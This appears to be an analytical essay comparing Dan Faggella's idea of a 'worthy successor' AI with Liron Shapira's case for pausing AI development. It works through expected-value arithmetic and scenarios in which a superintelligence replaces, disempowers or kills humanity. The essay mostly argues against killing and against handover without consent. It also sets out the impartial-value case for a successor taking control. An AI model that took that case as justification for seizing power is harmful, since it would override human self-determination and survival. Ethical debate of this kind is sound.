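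Timing is a bigger difference. Faggella's process starts with agreement on humanity's most distant goals, then works back through scenarios 100 to 200 years away and 20 to 60 years away before reaching present policy. He admits that agreement on the goals is probably impossible. If Shapira is right about the early 2030s, the delegates would still be trying to agree on those goals. A halt requires less agreement, because countries that want very different futures can all want to survive. But it is still a lot to ask, and Shapira, who told one LessOnline challenger that humanity is "generally insane", doesn't seem to expect it.

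### Wanting a successor and opposing this one

Someone could share Faggella's hopes and still support Shapira's pause. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that neither speaker gave, that a worthy successor is worth 20 and an unworthy one 0. Building now gives a 10% chance of a worthy one, for an expected value of 2. Waiting carries a 20% risk that humanity loses the opportunity altogether, which also counts as 0, but otherwise raises the chance to 50%. The expected value of waiting is then 80% × 50% × 20, or 8, so someone who would welcome a worthy successor should oppose building now.

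The result holds under quite large changes to any one of the probabilities. With the others unchanged, building now is better only if its chance of success is above 40%, if waiting raises that chance to less than 12.5%, or if the risk of losing the opportunity is above 80%. Smaller changes to several probabilities can reverse the result if they all favor building now.

| Change to the example | Build now | Wait |
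|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 |
| Building now has a 45% chance of success | 9 | 8 |
| Waiting raises the chance only to 12% | 2 | 1.9 |
| Waiting carries an 85% risk of losing the opportunity | 2 | 1.5 |
| The three probabilities become 20%, 30% and 40% | 4 | 3.6 |
| An unworthy successor is worth 15 | 15.5 | 14 |

Raising the value of a worthy successor doesn't change which option is better, since it multiplies the value of both equally. The value of an unworthy successor matters a lot. If it is above 12, building now is the better option. Lumpenspace, who expects any superintelligence to create far more value than exists today, sees the choice roughly this way. If an unworthy successor would be worse than nothing, for example because it was full of suffering, the case for waiting is stronger. The example also leaves out the interests of people alive today.

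Shapira puts the risk of a nuclear war that throws us back to the Stone Age at 1% a year. If such a war permanently ended the opportunity and nothing else threatened it, the cumulative risk would reach 20% after about 22 years of waiting. It would reach 80%, the point at which building now becomes the better choice, after about 160 years. Humanity would therefore have plenty of time for research, provided the research works.

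A company that paused alone would face worse odds. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival builds first. If the rival's AI also has a 10% chance of being worthy, pausing is worth 90% × 2 + 10% × 8, or 2.6, only slightly more than the 2 from building. If the rival is careless and its AI has only a 5% chance, pausing is worth 1.7, which is less than building. Each company can assume its rivals are careless, so a pause probably has to bind all of them.

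## A worthy successor that leaves no place for humans

Suppose humanity waits and the research works. In 2150 engineers build a mind that is conscious, enjoys its existence and keeps inventing good things nobody had imagined, so it has both traits Faggella asks for. Fifty years later there are no humans. Shapira's usual complaint doesn't apply, since what replaced us isn't worthless. Whether the outcome is acceptable depends largely on how the humans disappeared. They may have slowly turned themselves into something else, or the new mind may have killed them. In a milder version, humans are still alive but have no say in anything important.

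### What Faggella's definition leaves open

Faggella has written that a worthy successor would have more capability, intelligence and ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value than all of humanity", according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. On his view, a single mind could matter more than eight billion people combined. But the definition covers only the successor's abilities and moral value, so it doesn't require the successor to keep anyone alive. A being can have great moral value without being considerate of others.

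David Shapiro (2026) writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella believes we have a moral duty to bring about a superior species "and then step aside". Shapiro, who used to hold such a view and now rejects it, is summarizing Faggella second-hand. Stepping aside could mean giving up political power, having no more children or dying. It also sounds voluntary, which leaves it unclear what should happen to people who refuse.

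According to Vox, Faggella said at his New York symposium that it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is. The article describes successionists in general as willing to hand over the world even if "that means we go extinct." Faggella would apparently accept the end of the species for a good enough successor, but in these remarks he doesn't go so far as to accept that the successor may kill people.

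Faggella can also be read more gently, as questioning the assumption that humans must stay in charge without assuming that AIs must take their place. On The Trajectory, he asks "What should be the trajectory of intelligence beyond humanity?", and a guest could answer with an arrangement in which people and AIs share power. This reading fits his work as an interviewer quite well, but it fits his definition of a worthy successor less well, because there he prefers that the successor, not humanity, shape the future.

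He and Wright spent less than three minutes on whether AI will have any use for people, though this matters a lot for human survival. An AI that needed people would have a selfish reason to keep them alive. Otherwise, their survival would depend on its goodwill, which is not one of Faggella's two traits.

### What Shapira would accept

Shapira does not reject every succession. In his debate with Lumpenspace, he said he could take a "global cosmopolitan perspective" on later generations. But the good successors he mentioned, such as uploaded humans, all have some connection to people. He didn't say whether he would welcome an equally happy and inventive mind without that connection.

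A few minutes later, Shapira described a future in which an AI kills everyone, perhaps gruesomely, and follows an interesting morality of its own. He asked whether Lumpenspace meant that this future was fine even though we would think it bad, because past humans would have thought our society bad too. Lumpenspace said yes. Shapira replied that morality can change a little, and that ancient people would find parts of our society offensive but still think it broadly good. He objected that Lumpenspace was letting morality change so much that it broke down.

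Shapira's test for bending is whether at least a fifth of all past humans would approve of the result. This doesn't quite capture what is wrong with the future he had described, because it has people judge a society without considering how it came about. A people wiped out by settlers might admire the settlers' hospitals and still object to being wiped out. If the worthy successor's world were splendid enough, 20% of humans might approve of a description of it, including some who would fight to stay alive if the successor tried to kill them.

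He defined doom to Peter Clarke as the loss of nearly all future value, and this definition has a similar gap. By that standard, a successor that killed everybody and then filled the galaxy with wonderful lives would not count as doom. The gap probably comes more from the futures he expects than from a considered view that the killing would be all right.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Shapira would object. Weeks before the debate, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Shapira condemned the attack completely. He thinks the AI race has about an even chance of killing everyone by 2050, but he doesn't think this permits violence against the people running it. Someone who only added up expected lives might at least be tempted by such violence, though they could also condemn the attack as ineffective, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

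### Humans who choose to become something else

Homo sapiens could go extinct without anyone being killed. Over three centuries, people might replace failing organs, then add memory, then move their minds onto computers, while others raise digital children instead of biological ones. Eventually the last biological human would die of old age, surrounded by friends who used to be biological too.

Both men seem able to accept this. Faggella counts humans merging with machines as part of life's expansion, and Shapira calls himself a transhumanist. The change might start undramatically. Faggella told TechTarget that he expects most of us to have an AI agent we can interact with all the time, which he called a "wildly divergent change in the human experience".

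In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) thinks that accepting even this much is a mistake. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by AI still want posthumans to replace our biological species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. In Torres's view, the term "AI successionism" hides how widespread this wish for extinction is. The observation also applies to Shapira, who can imagine a good future with no biological humans. But you can only lump these futures together if you think the end of a species is bad even when every member gets what they want.

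Torres has a stronger argument about who gets to take part. One biologist at Faggella's symposium wanted AI to work out how humans should merge with it and then control its own evolution and ours. He acknowledged to Vox's reporter that only a select group of people would make it through the transformation. That group would choose the change, but it may be no more voluntary for everyone else than being killed.

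Even an open invitation could put people under pressure. If nobody will hire a worker without a brain implant, her consent to one means little. Philosophers also disagree about whether an uploaded copy of your mind would be you. If it wouldn't, and the scan destroys your brain, the procedure will kill you even though you agreed to it expecting to wake up in a computer. A gradual transition would be much easier to defend if people could stay as they were and still live decently.

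### Humans who live on without being in charge

A worthy successor could leave us alone, or look after us, and still make all the important decisions. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Faggella discusses the possibility of posthuman bliss through advanced simulations. If people could move into them, they might have very pleasant lives while something else ran the universe outside. Faggella's definition requires humans to give up control, so any who survive a full succession would live in a world run by something else.

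Shapira's main doubt is whether it would last. He told Lumpenspace that we live in what Robin Hanson calls a "dream time", a period when humanity has such an advantage over other animals that the struggle to survive and replicate has slackened. He compared it to the first ten years of professional basketball, when people didn't yet play hard. He expects powerful AIs to end this period with an all-out fight for resources, in which people who control nothing would do badly. This is also roughly why he thinks even aligned superintelligence leads to a lethal equilibrium. A worthy successor with no rivals would avoid the fight, and Shapira has conceded that one aligned AI in charge could work.

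In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at one of the big companies, who expected a benevolent AI to rule us permanently. It wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option and thought it much better than everybody dying. Teslo objects that even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination.

An essay published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, replies to this kind of worry partly by arguing that, on some plausible views, a system of government is good if it makes good decisions, whether or not people have democratic input. Few adults would accept that standard for decisions about their own lives. If a wise stranger offered to choose your job, spouse and hobbies, and would on average choose better than you, you could reasonably say no, but it is less obvious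 that you could reasonably refuse a similar offer on behalf of the rest of the galaxy.

Forethought's more troubling reply is that keeping humans in charge could disenfranchise many more beings than it protects. Digital minds might eventually outnumber people by billions to one. If those minds are conscious and each gets one vote, humans lose control democratically. If we deny them the vote, a tiny minority rules over everyone else because of what its members are made of. Anyone who wants permanent human control has to defend this minority rule or prevent the digital minds from being created.

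But the reply supports sharing power with minds that already exist, and doesn't justify a few companies creating those minds and presenting everyone else with the result. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. He writes that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public, while Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had rejected the idea a week earlier. If Williams is right about the public, lack of consent would be a serious obstacle to a handover even if the AI were certain to govern well, especially since voters couldn't later dismiss it.

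### A successor that kills

The best argument for accepting a successor that kills us is that, from an impartial point of view, total value matters regardless of who has it. If the successor's future contains a million times more joy and discovery than ours, losing humanity subtracts little from the total. On this view, objecting is like blocking the construction of a city to save your own garden.

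But the argument only compares a future with just the successor to a future with just humans, and there could be a future with both. Forethought suggests a compromise in which humans keep the resources near them. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the successor could get 1,000 units of value out of each star system, while humanity gets 1 unit out of ours. The successor would produce 100 trillion units by taking everything. Leaving us the solar system would reduce the total by 999 units, or about one part in 100 billion.

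A strict maximizer would take the solar system anyway, because doing so would still gain 999 units. Someone who counts killing eight billion people as a wrong worth 1,000 units would leave us alone. That penalty is large compared with the single unit humanity produces, but tiny compared with what the successor already has. So in the long run, only a very pure form of the impartial view favors killing us. The early years are a harder case, because the successor would start with only the Earth, and sharing it might slow down everything that comes later. Even so, a delay of a few centuries would be short for a civilization that might last billions of years.

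A more direct objection appeals to rights. Even if children deserve to inherit their parents' house, it is wrong for them to kill their parents to get it sooner. Similarly, even if Faggella is right that a greater mind deserves the future, it could still be wrong for that mind to kill anyone. This objection doesn't require humans to have a special status, because the right not to be killed could belong to any conscious individual who wants to go on living, including an AI that we were thinking of switching off.

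People who eat meat may find it awkward to rely on this. Most of us think it's acceptable to kill a cow for a fairly small benefit, partly because we think cows matter less than we do. If that reasoning is sound, a being far above us could use it to justify killing people. Meat eaters could respond by giving up beef, or by arguing that rights depend on passing a threshold rather than on rank. A person can understand a plan to kill them, object to it and make plans of their own, and would still have those abilities after meeting someone cleverer. Shapira used his threshold of generality only to explain why our judgment of the future counts for more than a rat's, but the same idea could support a right to life that a superintelligence would have to respect.

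A defender of total value may reply that rights protect the people who exist and ignore the trillions who could. But the people the successor would kill already exist and would lose everything, while leaving it unbuilt deprives no one. This suggests that the reason to create good lives is weaker than the reason not to end existing ones. Possible future lives still matter, or we would have no reason to leave our great-grandchildren a habitable planet. Someone who thinks more lives always outweigh fewer will disagree, and it is hard to see what argument would persuade them.

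Shapira would almost certainly object to the killing, though he hasn't addressed a case where the killer is a worthy successor. Faggella's position is less clear. His definition doesn't rule out such a successor, but he could easily add a condition that would.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

Rights don't explain why anyone should mind if humanity ends peacefully, say because people stop having children and leave the world to AIs. Anyone who finds that sad is sad about the loss of humanity itself. Larry Page would presumably have called that sadness speciesism, the word he used against Elon Musk.

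Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, defends a preference for humanity without insisting that humans stay the same. She points out that our species has always changed, and that farming reshaped our jaws by changing our diet. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* urges people to "remain profoundly human", and Samuel takes this kind of humanism to allow technology that cures disease but not technology that augments the species. She finds this humanism insufficient as a guide to the future, and grants that successionists are right to expect very different descendants in a thousand or a million years. But she objects to treating humans as disposable once something more valuable comes along, because in her view value is always value to someone.

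That puts Samuel fairly close to Shapira, since both accept large changes and want the future to stay connected to the people who began it. She also worries that some of the technology leaders drawn to successionism want to escape the control of democratic governments. If she is right, these leaders would be especially unwilling to seek the public's consent before handing the world to a successor.

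Friendship shows that loyalty can be reasonable without a claim to superiority. Suppose someone offers to replace your oldest friend with a stranger who is funnier, kinder and more reliable. You would refuse, and you wouldn't need to show that your friend is better in some other way. You value this particular person, not an amount of humor and kindness that someone else could exceed. People can value humanity in the same way. But while the example supports keeping your friend, it gives you no reason to stop the stranger from existing.

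Racists also appeal to loyalty to their own kind, so loyalty needs limits. A father may read bedtime stories to his own daughter and not to the girl next door, but he may not steal the girl's medicine. Similarly, a human preference for humans could justify refusing to hand over power or spending money to keep human culture alive, but not torturing a conscious AI or forcing it to work forever for our convenience.

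An AI could also be loyal to its own kind. If loyalty alone entitled each side to take as much as it could, the successor would win because it would be stronger. Humans therefore have a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to defend a limited loyalty that lets each side protect itself but not destroy the other.

It is also unclear what the loyalty is to. Biological humans 10,000 years from now might not care about our music, our jokes or our idea of fairness, while a digital child raised in a human family might care about all three. Lumpenspace told Shapira that we share very few of the things he values about humanity with monkeys, and Shapira's willingness to do without his genes suggests he would also choose the digital child. If he did, he would be loyal to a family and a culture that a machine could join. Faggella could accept much of that, but he wants the successor to go on to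 forms of value we can't imagine, and it might lose its attachment to us in the process.
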